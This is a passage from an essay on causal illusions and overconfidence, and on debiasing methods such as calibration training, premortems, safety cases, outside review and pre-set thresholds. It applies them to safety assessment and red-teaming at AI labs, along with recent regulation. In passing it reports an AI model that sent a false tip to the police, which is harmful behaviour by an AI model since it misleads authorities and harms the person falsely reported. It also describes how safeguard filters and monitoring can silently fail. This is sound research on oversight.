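Offering another explanation for success can also weaken the illusion. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who heard about another possible cause of the outcome gave their own actions less credit. But the effect depends on the wording. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people who compared their own influence with a separate cause claimed more control, as the researchers had intended.

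People can also credit the wrong cause. In another experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, some participants first formed a strong illusion that drug A worked. They then saw patients receive A together with a new drug, B, which was effective. These participants rated B lower than people with a weaker illusion about A did, although both groups had seen B succeed equally often. Similarly, a team that wrongly trusts an old safeguard may be slow to notice that only the new one is effective.

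Matute and colleagues report that when bad outcomes seemed to follow people's actions, telling them to act less and warning them about other causes strengthened the illusion. They recommend acting more often in such cases. They expect the usual advice to act less to hold when people act to prevent something bad, as in touching wood. Safeguards are closer to this second case, because people also use them for prevention.

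### Teaching people to make the comparison

In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) tested whether a lesson could teach the habit of comparing. They gave the lesson to teenagers aged about 14 or 15 at a summer camp on technology and robotics.

1. An instructor attached a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and claimed, in scientific jargon, that it improved mental and physical abilities.
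2. The students solved puzzles while wearing it, with no comparison. They then did physical exercises first without it and then with it, so that practice alone could improve the second attempt.
3. The instructor explained why a high success rate proves little unless one knows the rate without the treatment, and why the two conditions must otherwise be alike.
4. The students discussed what was wrong with the tests of the ferrite, and the instructor revealed the trick.

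The session lasted about 80 minutes. Half of the students did the drug task after the session, and the other half, the control group, did it before. Every student judged one useless drug and one that raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%.

| | Trained students | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 56% | 75% |
| Rating of the useless drug (0–100) | 31 | 62 |
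| Rating of the effective drug (0–100) | 72 | 70 |

The difference in ratings of the useless drug was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The equal ratings of the effective drug are just as important, because they show that the students hadn't become suspicious of everything after being fooled. But the researchers had data from only 60 students, all of whom had chosen a technical summer camp, and did no follow-up.

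*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) later tested a similar lesson on a much larger group, 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools, with a metal ring in place of the ferrite. Instructors hired for the project did the teaching, and the control group attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel. The training again weakened the illusion without reliably changing ratings of an effective drug, but the effect was 0.48 standard deviations, well under half the original effect. The researchers had to assign whole classes to the training or control group but analysed the students individually, which makes the result look more precise than it was.

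Six months later, 353 students from ten of the schools judged whether an injection made hostile aliens harmless. Trained students still had a weaker illusion than untrained students at the same schools, by 0.27 standard deviations, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 61% of untrained ones. Practice may explain some of this, because only the trained students had done a similar task in the autumn. The new story also had the same structure as the old one, with a treatment, a success rate and a rating at the end, so the result shows transfer to a new subject more than to a new kind of problem.

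*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that a version for undergraduates also worked in tasks where people only watched. Students in these tasks could not have improved by treating fewer patients, so they must have used the same evidence better.

More experience is no substitute for this training. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) found that people who saw 288 trials had about as strong an illusion as people who saw 48. This contradicts the Rescorla–Wagner model, which predicts that the illusion fades with enough trials.

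### Short instructions, payment and warnings

A lab would probably prefer a one-page reminder to an 80-minute lesson. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) tested a one-page explanation in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*. It told people that a drug works only if treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. A second experiment added three short exercises with feedback. Across both experiments, with about 500 people in total, the instructions lowered ratings of a useless drug by 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100, though the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 14 points. When 80% of patients recovered with or without the drug, people who had read the instructions still thought it helped.

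The instructions worked mainly by getting people to treat fewer patients. But in a later experiment that showed all the results together on one screen, the instructions improved judgments directly. People may find the right comparison easier to make when they don't have to build a table of the results from memory.

Explaining random assignment did not reduce the illusion. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) tested the argument that people who show the illusion may reasonably suspect that treated patients differ from untreated ones. Half of the 260 participants saw a coin toss decide who got the drug. They rated the useless drug at 54.5 on average, compared with 52.5 among the others. In a second experiment, the researchers explained why random assignment matters and let participants continue only if they had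 understood. This made no difference either.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, offered people up to £2 for an accurate rating of a drug's effectiveness, on top of £1 for taking part. The bonus had no detectable effect on ratings, whether people learned of it before seeing any patients or just before giving their answer. Instructions to find out whether the drug worked, by comparing recoveries with and without it, did weaken the illusion. The improvement was statistically significant only among people who had a generous budget for the drug, but the experiment did not show that it was smaller among those with a tight budget. The instructions also replaced the goal of curing patients, so we can't tell whether the new goal or the advice to compare recoveries weakened the illusion.

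Asking people to be unbiased is even less useful. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one supporting each side. Students usually find more fault with the study they disagree with. Telling them to be as objective as possible did not reduce this bias, but it shrank when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Stating the odds in Chodzyńska and Polak's card experiments had a similar advantage, because it gave people specific information they could use.

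### Considering the opposite

The method Lord and his colleagues used in studying biased reading of evidence can also improve confidence ratings. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and how sure they were of their choices. People who first wrote a reason why their answer might be wrong were somewhat better calibrated. Writing a reason in favour of their answer had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one.

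*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (Barberia, Tubau and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to the drug task. Psychology students first received a supposedly personal character description that was the same for everyone. They then tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most people suspect "numbers rising by two" and test only examples that fit, such as 10, 12, 14, so they never learn that any rising numbers follow the rule. The instructor explained both mistakes and recommended testing examples that don't fit the suspected rule.

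Among the 106 students, those who had received this lesson rated a useless drug 0.65 standard deviations lower than the others did, although the lesson had not covered drug trials. They also gave the drug to fewer patients, which accounted for the difference in ratings. Their belief in the paranormal was unchanged overall, falling only for predicting the future, and the lesson had used horoscopes as an example. The researchers did not measure overconfidence, and they tested everyone on the same day.

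Asking people for many counterarguments can make a bias worse. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found this in an experiment on hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew all along how something would turn out. They asked people to list ways an event could have ended differently, and listing ten increased the bias. People found it hard to think of ten and apparently concluded that there were few.

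### Calibration training and feedback

Feedback on stated probabilities addresses overconfidence more directly. In another 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback on how their stated confidence compared with their accuracy. People improved considerably, and nearly all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A three-session version of the training produced the same pattern.

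The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour and taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases and review their mistakes. Welton Chang and colleagues found that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, so an 11% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to about 0.18.

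The gain was modest, but the training took very few resources, and the improvement held up on questions the forecasters had never seen. The training also reduced overconfidence, though forecasters across the tournament were overconfident by only about three percentage points. They had chosen to enter a contest that scored them on accuracy, so they may not resemble people who make predictions as a small part of another job.

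The usual example for professionals is a group of geologists at Shell, whom Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker described in 1992. When the geologists gave wells a 40% chance of producing oil, only 10% to 20% did. Shell had them estimate the chances for old wells from the original files, then told them what the drilling had found. Their estimates became much better calibrated. However, there was no control group. Shell also had many similar past cases with known outcomes, which AI safety teams mostly lack.

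### One training session against several biases

Earlier attempts at general training against bias had mostly disappointed. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched a video. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% or more at both times.

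These are good results, but overconfidence and the illusion of control were not among the six biases. The most relevant was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge later tested whether the training helped when nothing reminded people of it. They gave 290 graduate students in professional programmes a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students had to decide whether a team should enter a car race after a series of engine failures. They could see the danger clearly only if they also looked at the races without failures, the kind of evidence that people neglect in the drug task. Students who had already done the training were 29% less likely to choose the dangerous option than students who had not yet done it. The students' timetables, rather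 than random assignment, determined who trained first, but this is still the closest any of these methods has come to being tested on a safety decision.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method as a way to let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Managers often hear that people are 30% better at identifying the reasons for a future outcome when they imagine it has already happened. The claim goes back to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people explain an event differently when they treat it as certain. The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not check whether those reasons were correct.

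In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its drawbacks or writing an ordinary critique did. But the researchers could not know how much confidence the plan deserved. If the plan was good, the premortem may have made the students' judgment worse. So a premortem probably does produce doubts that a team can investigate, but there is little evidence that it makes people's probability estimates more accurate.

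### The outside view

Someone who takes the outside view starts by ignoring the details of the present case and asking how similar cases turned out. People seldom do this unprompted. In experiments published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that students usually finished their work later than they had predicted, even though they knew they had been late before. Remembering earlier assignments did not correct this by itself, but predictions became more realistic when students had to explain how that experience applied to the current one.

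Professionals change their estimates too. Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private-equity investors to forecast the return on a current deal and then to think of similar past deals. The investors had forecast higher returns for the current deal, and many lowered their forecasts after the comparison. In the forecasting tournaments, people who reported using comparable cases also tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful forecasters are more likely to look up past cases and also do well for other reasons.

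Choosing which past cases to use for the outside view is difficult. If 2 of a lab's last 10 filters failed within a month, but 6 of the last 10 across the industry did, the estimated chance that a new filter will fail within a month is 20% based on the lab's record or 60% based on the industry's. A person who wants reassurance can choose the lab's record.

### Accountability

People who must justify their judgments may think harder, or may only prepare a better defence. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached their judgment. A lab employee who presents a finished assessment to a manager known to favour release does not meet the first two conditions, but may meet the third.

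Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand tournament forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Over ten months, both kinds of accountability helped, but forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Shorter laboratory studies had instead suggested that holding people responsible for their reasoning works better than holding them responsible for results.

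The results probably differ because tournament forecasters had many questions with clear answers, so their scores reflected skill reasonably well. By contrast, if a manager rewards a safety team whenever a release causes no disaster within a year, and 99 releases in 100 are harmless anyway, a careless team will nearly always earn the reward. When harms are rare, a lab therefore has little choice but to assess the team's reasoning.

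### Duration, transfer and professionals

| Method | Does the benefit last? | Does it transfer to unfamiliar problems? | Has it worked with professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in comparison | Six months, at roughly half strength | To a new story with the same structure | Not tested |
| Considering the opposite | Little evidence beyond one session | From number puzzles to a drug task | Yes, for a different bias |
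| Calibration training | Through long tournaments | Partly; to new questions about world events | Shell's geologists, with no control group |
| Morewedge's games and videos | At least two months | To a business case about safety | Graduate students only |
| Premortems | Unknown | Unknown | No good evidence on accuracy |
| Outside view | While people use it | Depends on finding similar cases | Investors changed their forecasts |
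| Accountability | Ten months, while in force | Across questions about world events | Volunteer forecasters only |

Evidence on professionals is the most limited. For considering the opposite, it comes from a study in 2000, in which Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car. The experts' estimates moved towards a price the researchers had mentioned, but moved less if the experts first gave reasons why that price might be wrong. The study tested the influence of a suggested number, not the experts' confidence in their own work.

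Changing the procedure has an advantage over training because nobody has to remember a lesson months later. If a lab's assessment form requires failure rates with and without a safeguard, staff will make the comparison even if they are still biased. But people can fill in a form without thinking, and none of these experiments followed an organisation long enough to see whether they do.

### When lower confidence makes judgments worse

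A method that lowers everybody's confidence helps those who were too confident and harms the rest. Suppose developers state the chance that a safeguard will survive a month of attacks, and a course persuades all of them to subtract ten points. The expected squared error of each forecast is

true chance × (1 − true chance) + (stated chance − true chance)².

| Stated chance before the course | True chance | Error before | Error after |
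|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.070 | 0.110 |

The overconfident developer's judgment improves, the accurate developer's gets slightly worse, and the cautious developer's gets much worse, perhaps enough to make them abandon a safeguard that works.

Some professionals are too cautious. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate but underconfident. The analysts should have moved their probabilities further from 50%, so a course on overconfidence would have pushed them in the wrong direction. It would have had the same effect on the finance students in Kraków, who underrated their control when it was strong.

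Lower confidence can also make developers more or less cautious about AI, depending on what they believed. A developer who goes from 99% to 90% sure that a model is safe becomes more cautious, but one who goes from 90% to 75% sure that it is dangerous becomes less cautious. A lab that wants more caution can require a lower risk before release, without asking its staff to report probabilities they don't believe.

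Barberia's training avoided this problem because it taught students to tell useless drugs from effective ones, and the experiment tested this by including an effective drug, which showed that they could. A fair test of any method at a lab would likewise need some safeguards that work well and some that don't. If staff lost equal confidence in both, the method would have made them more pessimistic without making them better at judging safety.

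None of these experiments measured AI developers' safety judgments, before or after training, and nobody appears to have published a test that did. Developers may do better than the schoolchildren, since most already know why an experiment needs a control group. But the psychology students probably knew that too, and without the lesson they still gave the useless drug to most of their patients.

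## What the evidence implies for risk assessment at labs

A lab has to assess its next model even if no one has tested debiasing methods on AI developers, but it can borrow procedures that have improved other people's judgments. In the table, "tested directly" means researchers ran experiments on the procedure itself, though never at an AI lab. "Inferred" means experiments on something similar suggest the procedure would help, and "only plausible" means it is supported by argument alone.

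| Procedure | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down predictions before tests | Inferred | People misremember their own forecasts |
| Fix thresholds in advance | Inferred | A hiring experiment; medical trials |
| Estimate independently, then discuss | Tested directly | Groups answering factual questions |
| Compare with past cases | Tested directly | Students' deadlines |
| Name a condition that would reverse the decision | Inferred | Students investing in a failing product |
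| Let someone other than the builder act on that condition | Only plausible | None |

### From prediction to release

Suppose a lab is about to test a filter meant to keep people from getting instructions for a weapon. Before the test, the engineer who built it writes, "I am 80% sure that the filter will stop at least 95% of the attacks in the new test set." Writing "The filter is robust" would be useless, because no result could clearly show she was wrong.

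An engineer needs a written record of her forecasts because people's memories of their forecasts shift towards what happened. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An engineer whose filter fails may likewise remember having doubted it, and then she has no reason to trust her next forecast less.

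The lab should also decide before running a test what result would be good enough. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported an experiment in which people considered a man and a woman for police chief. People tended to give more weight to whichever qualification the man had, whether it was street experience or education. The bias disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex. A team that likes its filter could similarly redefine a good test result to suit the filter.

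Medical trials offer a larger comparison. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

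Staff sometimes have a good reason to change a threshold after a test, such as discovering that some of the attacks were faulty. They can record both thresholds and ask whether they would have made the same change if the filter had passed.

Colleagues should send in their own risk estimates before they meet. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported that when 144 students could see each other's answers to factual questions, their answers became more alike without becoming more accurate on average. But discussion can help once people have formed their own views. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

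Looking up past cases takes little effort, but staff should write down which cases count as similar before they see how those cases turned out, so that nobody can pick the more reassuring set.

The last item on the engineer's record is a condition that would reverse the decision, such as "If two outsiders extract complete instructions within 30 days, we will restrict the model to verified customers the same day." In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that students put less additional money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets for it in advance. Such a condition works only if the lab can tell when it has been met. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police, so a 30-day condition about such behaviour would have had no effect.

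### Scoring the predictions

Once outcomes are known, a lab can score its forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the forecasting tournaments also used:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that a safeguard will hold, o is 1 if it held and 0 if it failed, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

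Suppose staff give each of ten safeguards a 95% chance of holding for a year, and two fail.

| Forecast for each | Squared error, each of 8 that held | Squared error, each of 2 that failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The first score is (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025)/10 = 0.1825. Nearly all of it comes from the two failures, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecast of 80% for each safeguard would have scored better, at 0.16.

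However, the comparison is too favorable to the 80% forecast. Eight of the ten safeguards held, so 80% was the best single probability to give all ten, but nobody could have known that until the year was over. Someone who could tell which safeguards were more likely to fail would have done even better. Giving 90% to the eight that held and 40% to the two that failed would have scored 0.04.

Ten cases are weak evidence of whether the staff were overconfident. If each safeguard really had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, two or more would still fail about 9% of the time, so the staff may have been well calibrated but unlucky. If the true chance was 80%, there was about a 38% chance that at most one safeguard would fail, and the overconfident forecast of 95% would then have scored better than an accurate forecast of 80%. With 100 safeguards, the chance of the overconfident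 forecast scoring better falls to about 3%.

Few labs have 100 comparable safeguards, and safeguards don't fail independently. If one new attack defeated both of the filters that failed, the two failures are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A lab can collect cases faster by forecasting smaller things, such as which tests a model will pass or how many incidents its monitoring will find next month. But in the calibration experiments, people's skill transferred only partly to new kinds of question, so accurate forecasts of next month's incidents would be weak evidence that a lab can forecast disasters.

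The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about rare events, so a lab could underestimate its worst risk tenfold and still have an excellent record. If a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the lab says 0.1%, its expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, than if it had said 1%.

### Safety cases

When numbers are this uninformative, the reasoning behind a judgment matters more. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used them, and some AI researchers want labs to write them too. A simple one for the filter might say that releasing the model will not help a novice make a weapon, because

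1. the model gives useful instructions only to someone who gets past the filter,
2. the filter stops nearly everyone who tries,
3. the filter runs on every conversation,
4. staff notice and close any gap before many people can exploit it.

Each claim would then point to evidence, such as test results for the second and server logs for the third.

Critics worry that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, made this objection in 2011 and recommended that analysts look for ways a system could be unsafe instead. A British inquiry had already described a bad example, the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that writing the safety case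 had become a paperwork exercise, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years.

Some experiments support the worry. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave participants invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Participants still believed in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and believed in it more strongly if they had written an explanation of it. In quiz experiments by Koriat and his colleagues, however, writing a supporting reason made no difference to people's confidence. The firefighter study is probably the better guide, because a safety case can take months to write, while a quiz answer takes only a minute to defend.

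Defenders of safety cases reply that explicit arguments are easier to challenge. A reviewer who reads that the filter runs on every conversation can ask for the logs. If Anthropic's staff had been required to show evidence each month for a similar claim about their classifier, they might have found the eleven-month gap much sooner. An explicit argument also shows how many claims must be true. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. A manager who hears each 95% estimate in a separate meeting might not realize that the combined probability is lower.

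The reply is convincing only if somebody attacks the argument. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". A lab could go further by assigning a colleague to write the best argument that the model is unsafe, using the same evidence, and giving both documents to whoever decides. The experiments on considering the opposite suggest this is promising, but nobody seems to have tested it on a safety case.

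### Mistaken models of what one controls

Engineers who study accidents can explain misjudged control without assuming that anyone is vain or optimistic. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues apply Leveson's method to AI. The method treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that act to keep a process within safe limits. An accident means that control has failed somewhere, which can happen even when every component is working as intended.

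Each controller acts on a picture of the process's current state, which engineers call a process model. An operator whose picture is wrong can do something dangerous for sensible reasons. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply.

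A dashboard at an AI lab can mislead staff if it shows that a filter is on but not whether it is catching anything. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake when they ran hacking tests in an environment they wrongly believed had no internet connection. A program that tried to reach an outside website before each test would have helped them much more than advice to be less confident.

So a risk assessment could list, for every safeguard,

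- what staff believe about its current state,
- which signal tells them so, and how old that signal is,
- what they would see if the belief were false.

If the third answer is "the same thing we see now", the lab needs a better signal. It could, for example, send a known dangerous request to the live system every hour and raise an alarm if the filter fails to block it. This would catch a filter that had stopped working, but not one that works as designed and misses a new kind of attack.

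Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a simple AI system in operation, with one controller, and leave out systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training. They also say it is an open question whether the method can be applied to AI far more capable than people. The method helps staff find possible causes of failure, but they do not measure whether staff who use it have fewer accidents.

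### What outside reviewers add

An outside reviewer didn't build the safeguard and won't lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. She may also know attacks that the lab hasn't considered. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation". Reviewers can also catch bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 assessment.

But reviewers who see only the lab's chosen evidence can share its mistakes, like the observers in the yoked experiments, and adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer's estimate is typically off by σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, the typical error of the average of n reviewers is

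σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Suppose each reviewer's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If five reviewers err independently, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 4.5 points. If they have read the same documents and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by about 8.2 points, and with 100 such reviewers it would still be off by about 7.8.

A reviewer should therefore ask for what the lab left out of its report, such as results with the safeguard switched off, tests staff abandoned, and safeguards they rejected. Ideally she would also run her own tests. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge anything.

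Reviewers also need some protection from the company they review. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to check some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

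The pollution study is the best direct test of outside review, but a second team can easily re-measure pollution, whereas nobody can re-measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Paying evaluators independently would therefore remove a reason to bias their conclusions, but it wouldn't guarantee that those conclusions were accurate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will answer their questions. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

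ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

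The three former employees give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked to have it removed once she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

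The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to discuss personnel matters in detail, and a lab has good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, since a leak could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who knows that a test went badly might say nothing because she is unsure what she may share, which would leave the evaluator with one-sided evidence.

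A lab and its evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. The agreement would protect honest staff and make real violations easier to prove. These benefits are only plausible, since nobody seems to have compared reviews with and without such an agreement.

### Laws and proposals

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these procedures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those that sign commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed.

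According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must compare their risk estimates with measurable tiers defined beforehand and consider independent experts' evaluations when these are required. The law firm BCLP says they must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. These requirements come close to fixing thresholds in advance, but each company writes its own criteria and can still set them at a level it expects to meet.

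California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach". According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, large developers must publish a framework for managing risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of certain catastrophic risk assessments. The law also extends whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

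*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Carnegie report argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Until then, it will rely heavily on evidence that companies select.

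Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks this requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal rules that go well beyond SB 53. He set out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Stanton (2026) describes them in more detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

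1. Companies would assess risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their release or internal use.
3. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
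5. The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The second and third principles address the weakness of outside review most directly because they would let outsiders collect their own evidence. A waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), and would help only if staff used it for tests that could change the decision. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for such research.

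Amodei's essay is also unusually direct about control. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This view alone is not a sign of an illusion, since developers do influence the risk. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. A risk assessment should specify that evidence, though an essay doesn't have to.

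A draft bill that Anthropic prepared in October was more specific. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular model could cause that much harm.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October, he had also objected that the draft bill's threshold for training computation would eventually apply to far smaller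 companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing a model costs $5 million, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. VandeHei and Allen note in reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter. Lawmakers could meet part of Sacks's objection by exempting small companies or paying for their tests, though an exemption would leave some dangerous models untested.

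Sacks's criticism applies mostly to mandatory testing and licensing, which are expensive. Writing down a forecast before a test, or collecting five colleagues' estimates before a meeting, takes a few minutes, so even a start-up could do both before any law requires it.

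## What the evidence implies for red-team design

Much of the evidence in a lab's risk assessment comes from red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find out how it fails. One successful attack proves that the model can fail in that way. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because a safeguard may have stopped them or they may have been poor attacks that would have failed even without it.

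### Why a clean result can mislead

Developers often choose the attacks themselves. This probably doesn't inflate their confidence by itself, since choosing among identical boxes did not make people noticeably more confident of winning. Which attacks they choose is a bigger worry. If a team, like software testers, prefers tests that a program ought to pass, it will mostly see its filter stop the requests it was built to stop. Public collections of attacks can be narrow too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that the prompts in two widely used collections were about three times as similar to one another as to real users' questions. But most real questions are harmless, so the collections could still resemble real attacks.

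Red-teamers inside a lab also know the system well. The experiments with familiar cards found that familiarity had no clear effect on confidence, and a tester who has spent months with a model does know more about where it might break. But she may share its designers' assumptions about what an attacker would try. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change which risks it finds, and red-teaming can miss important classes of risk.

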